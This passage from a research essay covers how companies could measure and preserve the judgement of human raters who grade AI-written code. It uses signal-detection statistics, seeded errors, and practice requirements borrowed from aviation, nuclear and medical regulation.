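$$\text{SE}^2 \approx \frac{H(1-H)}{n_f\,\phi(z_H)^2} + \frac{F(1-F)}{n_s\,\phi(z_F)^2}$$

where *H* and *F* are the hit and false-alarm rates, *n_f* and *n_s* are the numbers of faulty and sound programs in the test, and φ is the height of the bell curve at the point that *z* gives. With 100 faulty and 100 sound programs, the standard error is about 0.22 for the first test and 0.21 for the one that shows decay. The error in the difference between them is about 0.31.

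The programmer's drop of 0.46 is therefore only one and a half times its standard error, which is inconclusive. A rater whose ability hadn't changed would show a drop at least that large about 7 percent of the time. If a company tested 300 raters whose ability hadn't changed, about 20 would appear to have declined by at least this much.

Averaging over ten raters, each tested on separate programs, reduces the error to about 0.10, so a drop of 0.46 would be hard to attribute to chance. The programs have to be separate because a shared batch of unusually hard bugs would lower all ten scores together. But the company can't tell from an average which of the ten raters has got worse.

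Including more sound programs in each test also reduces the error. Gan and Gan point out that when false alarms are rare, most of the uncertainty comes from the sound items. With 400 sound programs in each test instead of 100, the error in our programmer's measured drop would fall from 0.31 to about 0.23.

Long tests take a lot of raters' time, though. The contractors who wrote critiques of code for McAleese and colleagues took a median of about 50 minutes per example, and at that pace 200 programs would take a month of full-time work. A test that required only a quick verdict would be much shorter. A company could also slip one test program a day into ordinary work, but 200 of them would take most of a year, and the rater's judgement might change in that time. Tests like these can probably detect only large declines in individuals, but they can detect much smaller ones in groups.

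A cheaper check is to give raters some items they have already judged. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) recommends that these repeats make up 5 to 8 percent of a rater's items, with at least 20 other items in between. It estimates that repeating 5 percent of the items would add $250 to a $5,000 project. Repeats only measure consistency, however, so they would not catch a programmer who misses the same time-zone bug both times.

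### Testing with and without the AI

Gan and Gan set out a fuller procedure for any organisation that relies on people to check automated work. The organisation first decides which kinds of error matter, then assembles cases that the reviewers haven't seen and whose correct answers independent experts have settled. If natural errors are too rare, it plants known mistakes, called seeded errors, in work that someone has otherwise verified. Reviewers judge some cases with their usual AI aid and others without it, and the organisation counts false alarms as well as misses.

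Comparing the reviewers' scores with and without the aid shows how much the aid contributes. In Gan and Gan's model, the squared d′ values of independent sources of evidence add up. They imagine reviewers who catch 50 percent of errors alone and 91.1 percent with the aid, with 5 percent false alarms both times. The reviewers' d′ is 1.645 alone and 2.993 with the aid. The squares are 2.71 and 8.96, so the aid adds 6.25. The organisation can then score the aid alone on the same cases. If its squared d′ is well above 6.25, the aid may be finding mostly what the reviewers would have found anyway, or the reviewers may be using its output badly, for example by accepting its mistakes.

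Those figures are invented for illustration. In a real test of this kind, *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked the output of an AI system that rates teaching videos. They caught 44 percent of the planted errors and objected to 10 percent of the correct outputs, for a d′ of about 1.1. Experts who recognised a problem often left their own rating unchanged. A test for AI raters should therefore record the final score as well as any comments, because the score trains the reward model.

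Repeated tests can also show how much skill people keep. Gan and Gan write this as

$$y_{\text{next}} = q\,y_{\text{now}} + u$$

where *y* is a person's squared d′ without the aid, minus the squared d′ of people who lack training in the task. The share of skill that survives from one test to the next is *q*, and *u* is whatever practice and training add. If untrained people had a d′ of 0.5, the programmer whose d′ fell from 2.12 to 1.67 would have kept about 59 percent of their skill, assuming nothing they did that year counted as practice. But they graded code all year, which may count as practice, so the company would have to record hours of grading and hours of coding separately.

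A lucky score on the first test can also make someone seem to have forgotten something by the second. Gan and Gan correct for this by splitting each test in half and using the score on one half to remove the effect of luck on the other.

Raters should take each test at a similar point in the working day. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) uses records from people who each labelled 200 images in one session. One of them improved at first, stayed near perfect for a long stretch, then got worse and partly recovered. The researchers picked this person for how clear the changes were, so most people probably vary less. Still, a company that tested a rater in the morning one year and late in the evening the next could mistake tiredness for a lasting loss of judgement.

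Lack of effort is hard to distinguish from lack of skill. One way to tell them apart is to give some tests openly, with a bonus for accuracy, and hide others in ordinary work. A programmer who rates code well on the open tests but badly on the hidden ones has probably stopped trying hard, and coding practice may not help. The company should tell raters in advance that it uses hidden tests and what happens to people who do badly.

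The test also needs both old and new programs. If half the raters judge one set of old programs first and another set later, and the rest do the reverse, any difference in difficulty between the sets cancels out. A lower score the second time then suggests that raters have forgotten something. New programs show whether raters have kept up with the field, but working programmers must take the same test for comparison, because the new programs may be harder.

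### Rare faults and planted ones

As models improve, raters see fewer faults, and people are more likely to miss things that rarely appear. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes the original experiment, in which people missed 7 percent of targets when half the images contained one and 30 percent when only one in a hundred did.

Most of the low-prevalence effect seems to be a change in strictness. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people were much less ready to report one, by about 1.8 standard deviations, but their ability to tell targets from non-targets (d′) did not reliably change. Smaller studies tended to find larger shifts in strictness, so the true average shift may be smaller. Radiologists and airport security officers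 showed no clear difference from novices.

If this applies to code, a programmer could miss far more bugs without losing any ability. With the same d′ of 2.12, a programmer who wrongly flagged only 2 percent of sound programs would catch 53 percent of faulty ones instead of 80 percent.

The shift can also go the other way. Caruso and colleagues describe experiments in which people sorted items one at a time without learning whether they were right. As one category became rarer, people put more borderline items into it. A rater who rarely sees a serious bug might start to reject code that is merely clumsy. Feedback after every item tended to make people more reluctant to report rare targets. Since most raters get little feedback, it is hard to predict which way they will drift, but counting false alarms would show the direction.

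To keep this effect out of the results, every test should contain the same share of faulty programs. That share will usually have to be higher than in ordinary work, because if one program in 50 is faulty, a test with 100 faulty programs would otherwise need 5,000 programs. The hit rate on a test where half the programs are faulty will probably overstate how many bugs raters catch at work, but d′ should be a fairer guide.

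*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) describes a system, mandatory at airports in many countries, that tests screeners by projecting images of weapons into X-rays of passengers' bags. Screeners get immediate feedback when they spot one, and must take more training if their monthly results fall below a standard.

But planting faults changes how people search. In Becker and colleagues' first experiment, 102 students looked for a letter that appeared in a tenth of the displays. They found it more often when the researchers added 50 displays with feedback, at least half of which contained the letter, and false alarms stayed rare. The next experiment had two possible targets, and the students improved more on the one planted more often. If a company plants many time-zone bugs, its raters may therefore become excellent at finding those,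 and the company may learn little about the rest of their judgement. It should vary the kinds of bug and keep some kinds only for tests without feedback.

Planted bugs also differ from natural ones. Contractors in McAleese and colleagues' study added subtle bugs to AI-written code. These bugs were more serious on average, and harder for people to find, than natural bugs that raters had already caught. The natural bugs were probably easier to find because someone had already noticed them. Neither set included natural bugs that every rater had missed. A company could look for such bugs in programs that its raters approved but that later failed in use.

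People can plant only the mistakes they know about. If programmers who left the field in 2023 write the test, it won't include mistakes caused by a library released in 2025, and every rater may appear to have kept up. Working programmers should therefore plant the mistakes, or at least review the list.

### When the answer key is wrong

Experts can be wrong about which answers are correct. In *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) gave AI systems 50 unpublished problems in theoretical physics, with solutions supplied by specialists. The researchers first marked several answers from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra wrong, but when they checked with the specialists, they found subtle errors in the original solutions. After the specialists corrected these, all of the disputed answers were right, and Astra's final score was 49 out of 50.

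Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, found the same problem on a larger scale. Physicists examined questions that leading models had apparently failed in six widely used tests. In the three tests that drew on published exercises and exams, they traced 148 of 152 apparent failures to bad questions, wrong reference answers or faulty automatic grading, and four to the model. This suggests that as models get better, a larger share of their apparent mistakes will be mistakes in the answer key. It doesn't mean that most of the answer keys were bad, because from those three tests the physicists examined only questions on which every attempt had been marked wrong.

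Errors in the answer key could easily look like decay in raters. Suppose 10 percent of the programs that a key lists as faulty are really sound, and 10 percent of those it lists as sound are really faulty. A programmer who truly rejects 80 percent of faulty programs and 10 percent of sound ones would appear to reject 73 and 17 percent. Their d′ would come out at 1.57 instead of 2.12, a bigger loss than the real drop of 0.46 in our example. If the key were equally bad in both years, its errors would instead hide part of that drop, which would look like about 0.31.

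Seeded errors reduce the problem, because whoever planted a bug can demonstrate it with a test that the program fails. It is harder to be sure that a program is sound. If a rater rejects a program that the key marks as sound, the rater may have found a real bug that everyone else missed, so the company should ask a working programmer to look again. It should also recheck a random sample of verdicts that matched the key. Otherwise it will miss errors in the key where raters made the same mistake as its author.

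### An experiment that could settle the question

Even a perfect test can't show why a rater got worse, because raters who have stopped writing code may differ in talent or interest from those who still write it.

Gan and Gan propose an experiment on one possible cause of decline, reliance on an AI checker. An organisation would introduce the checker to its teams in random order, so that some teams would have used it for longer than others. It would test everyone without the checker before the rollout and repeatedly afterwards. Every team would eventually get the checker, which makes the plan easier to accept, and the random order helps to separate the checker's effect from other changes over time. They also suggest randomly assigning some teams to extra training to find out whether it prevents a decline.

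That design compares people who have used an AI checker for different lengths of time. To find out whether raters need to perform the task, a company would have to randomly assign some of them to write code as well as grade it. It could recruit former programmers who now grade code and have no other programming work. One group would spend half a day a week writing and debugging programs, and the other would spend the same time on paid work unrelated to code. Both groups would grade for the same number of hours and get the same break from grading, so boredom would be unlikely to explain a difference between them.

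A difference of 0.2 in d′ would be worth detecting because it means about six more missed bugs per 100 faulty programs. With 100 faulty and 100 sound programs in each test, luck alone makes one rater's measured change vary by about 0.31. If people's true changes also vary by about 0.3, which is a guess, each group needs roughly 75 people to finish for an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference. If half drop out, the company must start with about 300 people. Halving the length of the tests would raise the number who must finish to about 110 per group, but would reduce total testing time.

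The experiment should probably last at least two years, with a test every six months. Experienced programmers may lose skill too slowly for a one-year study to detect. Three years would match our programmer's case more closely, but more people would leave. The company should pay those who leave to come back for the tests, so that the results don't depend only on the raters who stayed.

If the grading-only group declined and the other group didn't, lack of practice would be the likely cause. If both groups kept their d′, grading would seem to be enough to maintain judgement for that long. If both declined equally, the cause would more likely be something that half a day of coding can't fix, such as falling effort or too little contact with working programmers. Adding a third group that spends the half day studying bugs they had missed would show whether feedback works as well as practice,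 but it would require about 150 more recruits.

Some people in the grading-only group would probably write code at home. If a third of them coded as much as the other group, the difference between the groups would shrink by about a third. The company should ask everyone how much they code in their own time, but still compare the groups as originally assigned, since the people who choose to code at home may be the ones who would have kept their judgement without it.

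## Ways to keep raters practising and what they cost

An experiment like that would take at least two years, and raters have to keep grading in the meantime. Several professions adopted practice floors without waiting for such evidence. These rules require people to do a minimum amount of the work in each period to stay qualified.

### Rules that make professionals practise

*Conditions of licenses*, a section of the US Code of Federal Regulations, requires nuclear power plant operators to work at least seven 8-hour shifts or five 12-hour shifts every calendar quarter. Operators who fall short must spend 40 hours on shift under another operator's direction, including a complete tour of the plant, before they can go back to the controls.

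This rule counts time in the job. *Operators' Licenses*, the part of the Code of Federal Regulations that contains it, defines active work as holding a position on the shift crew that requires a licence. On most shifts that probably means watching a plant run normally, which Bainbridge thought did little to prepare people for a fault. The regulator therefore also requires operators to take an operating test every year and practise specified emergencies, on a simulator where necessary, as Gan and Gan describe. *Training, examination, and proficiency program*, a newer set of reactor rules in the same code, sets no fixed number of shifts. Each plant designs its own programme for keeping operators proficient and submits it to the regulator for approval. Operators take an examination at least every two years, and those who fail come off duty until they have retrained and passed.

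The minimum for airline pilots is much lower. *Pilot qualification*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, requires them to have made three takeoffs and landings in the same type of aeroplane within the past 90 days, which they can do in a good enough simulator. Pilots who miss the deadline have to make three more under supervision, one of them with a simulated engine failure, so returning takes more skill than staying current. The rule doesn't specify how much of each landing the pilot must fly by hand. *Pilot qualifications*, a similar rule in the Code of Federal Regulations for smaller commercial operators, counts only landings in which the pilot was the "sole manipulator of the flight controls".

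The U.S. Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General's *Enhanced FAA Oversight Could Reduce Hazards* (2016) reports that senior officials at the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US airlines, thought airline pilots used automation 90 percent of the time but had no industry-wide data to confirm it. Only two of the nine airlines that the auditors visited had analysed how often their pilots used the autopilot. Two airlines discouraged pilots from flying by hand in normal conditions. One of them allowed it only in "low-threat" environments, which its managers said their pilots rarely, if ever, flew in.

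The airlines couldn't have learned how well their pilots flew by hand just by asking how often they did it. The auditors cite a study of 30 experienced airline pilots, 80 percent of whom said they usually flew by hand below 10,000 feet. The researchers had them fly several manoeuvres using only basic instruments and scored them on a five-point scale, on which the FAA's standard was 4. Average scores ranged from 2.4 to 3.2. These pilots had presumably all met the 90-day rule, so the scores show that people can meet a minimum practice requirement without having the skill it is supposed to protect. They don't prove that the pilots had got worse, because nobody had tested them years earlier.

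There is some evidence that practice itself helps. Gan and Gan cite a study of 126 randomly selected airline pilots in which recent flying predicted performance on a hand-flown approach better than total flying experience did. But pilots who fly by hand more often may have been better at it to begin with.

Raters who only judge could meet the kind of minimum that the United States sets for radiologists who read mammograms. *Quality standards*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, requires these radiologists to read at least 960 examinations in 24 months. Those who fall short must read up to 240 under supervision before they can work alone again. The same regulation separately requires the technologists who take the images to perform 200 examinations in 24 months. Neither group has to do any of the other's work. The rule for radiologists counts readings whether or not they were right. When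 proposing the rule, the government acknowledged in the Federal Register (1996) that no continuing test of competence in reading mammograms existed.

Imaging Technology News (2011) reports a simulation by Buist and colleagues, based on their finding that radiologists who read more mammograms have fewer false alarms. If the minimum were raised to 1,000 mammograms a year, about 44,000 fewer of the 34 million women screened annually would be recalled, or only about one woman in 780. Buist warned that a higher minimum could leave some areas short of radiologists. A data company that sets a minimum would face the same problem if good raters quit rather than meet it.

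### Witnesses who must still treat patients

Some US states go further and require people who judge medical work to do that work themselves. In Ohio, doctors who testify about whether another doctor was negligent must spend at least half their professional time treating patients or teaching. In *Johnson v. Abdullah* (2021), the Supreme Court of Ohio applied this rule to Ron Walls, a doctor who had become the chief operating officer of a hospital system. Walls was responsible for the quality and safety of all its patient care, but estimated that about 90 percent of his job was purely executive or administrative. The court decided that he should not have testified.

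The court relied on two reasons from an earlier case. It wanted to keep out doctors who make a living as professional witnesses, and it thought that people without experience in "the very field they seek to judge" may have unreliable opinions. Under the court's test, pathologists and radiologists qualify even if they never go to the bedside, because their work is part of a patient's care. By that standard, a programmer who debugs colleagues' code all day would count as practising, but a manager who approves budgets for the same team wouldn't.

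States differ on how much practice an expert witness needs and when. The Michigan Legislature's *Qualifications of expert witness in action alleging medical malpractice* requires witnesses to have spent most of their professional time in practice in the year before the disputed treatment, and the Kansas Legislature (1986) requires half in the two years before. The West Virginia Legislature presumes witnesses are qualified if they spent 60 percent of their professional time in practice at the time of the injury, but the other side can challenge this. Ohio's court looked at what Walls was doing at the time of the trial, but the state changed the timing in 2023, according to a law firm's summary, Bricker Graydon's *Expert Competency Rule Change Reverses Effects of Johnson v. Abdullah*.

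The dates suggest that lawmakers had more than one aim. In Michigan, a surgeon who retired soon after the disputed operation can still testify about it years later. That suits the aim of finding someone who knew how surgeons worked at the time, but not the aim of finding someone whose judgement is still fresh. Raters judge new code, so for them the two aims coincide.

No known study has compared people's ability before and after any of these minimum practice requirements took effect, or the accuracy of practising and retired witnesses.

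### What an hour of practice costs

Suppose our programmer grades code for 30 hours a week and takes 20 minutes over each grade, which makes 90 grades. If they spend three of those hours each week writing a program like the ones they grade, they complete 81. A company with 300 such raters would have to hire about 33 more to get the same number of grades.

Meeting the professional floors would reduce the programmer's output by anywhere from almost nothing to half. The programmer would otherwise complete 1,170 grades in a 13-week quarter.

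| Floor | Hours of coding a quarter | Grades lost a quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Three programs a quarter, like the airline pilots' three landings | 9 | 27 (2%) |
| One program a week | 39 | 117 (10%) |
| Seven 8-hour shifts a quarter, as for reactor operators | 56 | 168 (14%) |
| Half of working time, as for Ohio's witnesses | 195 | 585 (50%) |

The mammography rule would cost nothing, because the programmer would reach 960 grades in less than 11 weeks of ordinary work.

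Whether writing one program a week is worth the loss of nine grades depends on how much the practice improves the programmer's grading. Suppose the programmer catches 65 of 100 faulty programs without practice and 72 with it, a gain of about 0.2 in d′. If one program in ten is faulty, without practice they see nine faulty programs a week, catch 5.9 and approve 3.2. With practice they see about eight and catch almost as many, 5.8, but approve only 2.3. The difference matters because approving a faulty program trains the reward model on a wrong label, while a missing grade only leaves it with slightly less data. If coding doesn't improve the programmer's judgement, though, the company loses a tenth of its grades without any gain in accuracy.

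A company may recover some of the cost of practice by using the programs its raters write. InstructGPT's labelers wrote example answers that OpenAI used for training, and practice programs could be used the same way, or as reference answers for other raters. But a company that needs the programs may start to assign whatever its customers want, and raters could end up writing the same kind of program every week.

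### Practice that raters get while grading

Some ways to practise take less time than writing programs from scratch. The amounts in this table are assumptions chosen to make the costs comparable.

| Design | Amount | Grades lost a week, out of 90 | Other costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering before seeing the AI's answer | 18 items, 5 extra minutes each | 4.5 | Few |
| Repairing outputs as well as scoring them | 5 repairs, 40 extra minutes each | 10 | Someone has to check the repairs |
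| Prompt feedback on seeded errors | 4 planted items, 25 minutes each | 5 | Working programmers have to plant the errors |
| Tasks from scratch | One 3-hour program | 9 | Someone has to set the tasks and comment on the results |
| Simulated cases | One 1-hour case | 3 | Cases are slow to build and wear out |
| Rotation | 5 weeks of coding a year | About 9, averaged over the year | Others have to cover the rater's absence |
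| Part-time raters with jobs in the field | 10 hours of grading a week each | None | Three times as many people to recruit and train |

The first design probably costs the least money. Raters record their own verdict before they see the AI's critique or score, so they keep practising unaided judgement and the company gets a regular record of how well they do it. Mitchell and colleagues recommend this to stop people anchoring on the machine's opinion. They cite Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, who found that making people think before accepting AI advice can reduce over-reliance, although users may like such systems less. The evidence for lasting benefit is discouraging. In the false-news study by Rani and colleagues, people judged every item alone before discussing it with the chatbot, and their unaided accuracy still fell by the end. Raters could also enter a quick guess, knowing they can change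 it once the critique appears. A company could discourage that by paying a bonus for accurate first verdicts.

Raters practise more of the task when they repair faulty code. A rater fixing a function must find out why it fails, change it and run it again, and so learns whether the diagnosis was right. The best evidence that this helps comes from Anthropic's experiment with a new programming library, in which people who worked without an AI assistant ran into more errors and later did better on questions about debugging. That experiment was about learning a skill, and nobody has tested whether repairs stop experienced programmers from losing one. Because repair starts from the model's design, a rater who patches the time-zone bug may never ask whether the program should have stored dates that way. A rater who thinks a faulty program is sound also won't repair it.

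Seeded errors can address that last problem, because a rater who approves a program with a planted bug sees the bug within minutes, while they still remember why they thought the code was fine. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, people who had just seen their results resolved far more hidden faults, though only within a single session. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that a missed error could trigger a break, a change of task or retraining. They also warn that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, and that managers may use the results to evaluate staff. Raters who expect to lose work over a missed bug have a reason to flag everything, which would produce more false alarms without improving their judgement.

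### Practice that takes raters away from grading

Raters need time to write code to maintain the skills they use only when writing it. Mitchell and colleagues propose that people who oversee AI should regularly do the underlying task without its help. Two findings give this some support. The pilots' recent flying predicted how well they flew by hand, and Tatel found that people lost accuracy more slowly when they had occasional chances to perform a task. Both findings are about doing the task, and neither establishes that practice also helps people judge it.

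A minimum practice requirement would most likely fail because raters can ask an AI to write the program. A pilot who evaluates other pilots for the FAA told auditors that most of them "turn on the autopilot as soon as they can" during evaluations, to reduce the risk of a mistake. Raters have the same incentive if their practice programs count towards a performance review. A rater who used an AI would submit a very good program and be recorded as meeting the requirement without having practised.

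A company could make cheating less attractive by paying raters for their practice time without scoring the programs they write, and measuring their ability separately with a supervised test. Raters could also explain their program to a colleague, or add a feature on the spot when the colleague asks for one. Both are difficult for someone who has only pasted the program in. Blocking AI tools on the company's computers would help less, since most raters work at home and own a phone.

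Part-time raters who still work in the field get their practice from another employer. They also talk with other practitioners, which Collins and Evans think is what keeps judgement sound. The expert-witness laws are meant to guarantee this arrangement, and it already exists to some extent, since about half of the annotators Oxford Economics surveyed had another job or business. But a job title doesn't show what someone does all day. Walls was a distinguished doctor who no longer treated patients. A senior engineer in 2026 may spend the day approving code that AI agents wrote, which is much the same as rating. A company that relies on outside jobs for practice should ask raters what they produced themselves last month, and the study of the 30 pilots is a reason to look at some of that work.

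Mitchell and colleagues suggest rotating people between tasks, or between versions of the same task with and without AI. A rater could spend five weeks a year on a software team and the rest grading, for about the same loss of output as writing one program a week. Five weeks is long enough to see a design decision cause trouble later, unlike a three-hour exercise. But the rater would then go 47 weeks without writing any code, and research on skill loss suggests that skills last longer when people spread out their practice. The software team would also have to find useful work for someone who is about to leave. Mitchell and colleagues have no data on whether rotation preserves skill.

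Simulated cases pack rare events into a short time. A reactor operator might go a whole career without a serious accident and still handle several on a simulator. For a programmer, the equivalent could be a small program that loses customers' payments once a month, along with the logs and an hour to find out why. Gan and Gan cite a review in which medical students and doctors learned specific clinical skills better through simulation with deliberate practice than through traditional training. They add that simulated cases may not cover the range of problems people meet in routine work. According to the auditors, a 2013 NASA study found that pilots who had practised emergencies in predictable training sessions didn't necessarily respond well when similar emergencies came unexpectedly. A rater who opens a case labelled "find the fault" already knows there is one, so some cases should contain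 no fault.

Seeded errors with feedback and the rule of answering first look like the best place to start for preserving judgement without losing many grades, because raters practise judgement directly. These methods can't replace what raters would learn from writing code, if that turns out to matter. A company might therefore also have raters write one program a month, losing about 2 percent of its grades, while it runs the experiment to find out whether to require more.

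### When the task takes most of a week

AI models can now do tasks much longer than three-hour programs. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update from the evaluation organisation METR, reports that public models now succeed half the time on tasks that would take a skilled person up to about 27 hours.

Building a project of that size would take our programmer 27 of their 30 hours a week. If grading still takes a ninth as long as building, the programmer can grade a project in three hours, or ten projects a week. In a week spent building one, they would have time to grade only one. Building a project once a quarter would take 7 percent of the programmer's time, less than the 10 percent needed to write a three-hour program every week, but it would leave almost three months between projects. A programmer who spent three hours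 a week on a project would need nine weeks to finish it.

Practising on parts of a project, such as one function or one bug, would be much easier. That may be enough to keep up the skills each part needs, but some of the worst faults in large projects come from how the parts work together. Suppose one part of a billing system records times in the customer's time zone and another part reads them as London time. Each does what its author intended and passes its own tests. A rater who has practised only on single functions could read both and approve them, because the mistake is visible only when the two are compared.

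Evidence from other fields gives reason to doubt that practising only parts of a task is enough. The airline pilots in the study by Casner and colleagues could still tune a radio beacon, but often lost track of where they were in the flight. Radiologists who read more screening mammograms weren't consistently better at reading the more involved diagnostic ones. Neither study tested part-task practice directly.

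Raters could practise on something larger than a single function but smaller than a whole project. Nine raters could each build one part of the same project in three hours, then spend another hour making the parts work together, when they would discover problems such as two parts using different time zones. A rater could also take over a half-finished project, or do only the first three hours of one, when people make the decisions that cause trouble later. To test whether this works, a company could plant some faults inside single parts and others between parts. If raters who practise on parts keep finding the faults inside them but start to miss the faults between them, they need to practise on larger pieces.

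Practice time is also too scarce for raters to spend on work that a machine can check. Tomašev and colleagues distinguish tasks whose results are easy to verify, such as mathematical proofs, from open-ended research, which needs costly oversight. Raters will probably gain most from practising open-ended research. But if models start to complete projects that no rater could, however long they had, practice won't enable raters to judge them.

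### Why a better critic can lead to less practice

A company that can afford practice may still decide against it. Gan and Gan explain why using a mathematical model of an organisation whose staff check work alongside an automated checker, which sometimes fails and leaves them to manage without it. The organisation decides how much practice and training to pay for by weighing their cost against the harm that undetected errors cause. The figures below come from a simulation with invented inputs, not from a real organisation.

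| Automated checker | Share of routine work kept for practice | Errors caught while the checker works | Errors caught when it first fails | Errors caught ten periods later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least informative | 100% | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.8% |
| Intermediate | 31% | 91.1% | 50.0% | 74.6% |
| Most informative | 0% | 99.3% | 21.5% | 71.5% |

If the checker already catches nearly everything, a more skilled employee adds little on an ordinary day. The last hour of practice is no longer worth the time, so the organisation cuts it. When the checker fails, the staff catch about a fifth of errors, not many more than the 12.6 percent that untrained people would catch. The organisation starts to rebuild their skill at once and mostly catches up within ten periods.

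The managers in the model know that skills fade, and their organisation bears the full cost of every missed error. They still cut practice because it's cheaper overall, and on average they are right. Over a long history, the organisation with the best checker misses 8.8 percent of errors, compared with 15.0 percent for the one with the worst. But during failures, the organisation with the best checker misses more, 41.3 percent compared with 23.0 percent.

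For a data company, the checker would be an AI critic. The critic usually doesn't have to break down completely for the model to apply. A new language model might make a kind of mistake that the critic has never learned to recognise. Raters would then have to find it alone, and they might not be able to.

The result assumes that human skill and a better checker can replace each other. If a critic's comments are useful only to raters who understand the code, a better critic could make skill more valuable, and the company would have a reason to pay for more practice. Gan and Gan point out that organisations can test this by measuring whether the checker improves skilled people's performance more than unskilled people's. The model also doesn't cover raters who work without a critic.

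A practice floor would prevent the cuts. For example, the organisation could be required to always have staff who can catch at least half of all errors without the checker. In the simulation, this adds no cost with the two weaker checkers, because the organisation would keep that much skill anyway. With the best checker, it adds about 15 percent to the total cost of upkeep and errors. A cheaper emergency measure is to accept more false alarms while the checker is down. If staff flag 20 percent of sound work instead of 5 percent, those with the least practice catch 50.6 percent of errors instead of 21.5 percent.

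Gan and Gan suggest borrowing three things from the reactor rules: a minimum amount of unaided checking, a regular unaided test, and a supervised return for people who fall below the minimum. They would base the minimum on how many errors the organisation needs to catch rather than on hours. A rater who only judges could meet it, because it requires people to check work without the machine but not to produce any.

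### How much skill to hold in reserve

The organisation could also do without regular practice and promise to retrain people when it needs them. Gan and Gan also show why that promise isn't enough if retraining takes time. Suppose the staff need a certain amount of skill, which we can call 1, and lose 10 percent of what they have in each period. Training that begins when the checker fails starts to help four periods later. Staff who have exactly 1 at the start will have 0.9, 0.81 and then 0.729 in the next three periods, so they fall short until the training takes effect. To have enough in all four, they must start with

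$$\frac{1}{0.9^3} \approx 1.372$$

times the skill they need. In general, if a share *q* of skill survives each period and training takes *L* periods, they need 1/*q*^(*L*−1) times the requirement.

Skill here means a person's squared d′ minus the squared d′ of someone without training, so having 37 percent more skill doesn't mean catching 37 percent more bugs. Suppose a company needs raters who, without the critic, catch 65 of 100 faulty programs and wrongly reject 10 of 100 sound ones. If untrained people have a d′ of 0.5, the raters would have to catch about 74 of 100 faulty programs at the start to stay above 65 until the training takes effect.

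This calculation uses hypothetical inputs, and the result changes a good deal with them. A loss of 5 percent a period would require a reserve of 1.17 times the need, and a loss of 20 percent would require 1.95. Nobody knows which figure is right for raters, or whether a period should be a month or a year. The calculation also assumes that the staff gain nothing from working without the checker. A smaller reserve would be enough if unaided grading is itself good practice, or if the company has already scheduled training or can bring in working programmers at short notice.

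The delay before retraining takes effect matters as much as the rate of loss. If retraining took effect in the third period instead of the fifth, a 10 percent loss would require a reserve of only 1.11. People usually relearn a skill faster than they first learned it, and reactor operators return to work after 40 supervised hours. A company might therefore find it cheaper to get good at retraining than to keep everyone in constant practice. It could check this by giving a few raters who haven't coded for years a week with a software team, and testing them before and after.
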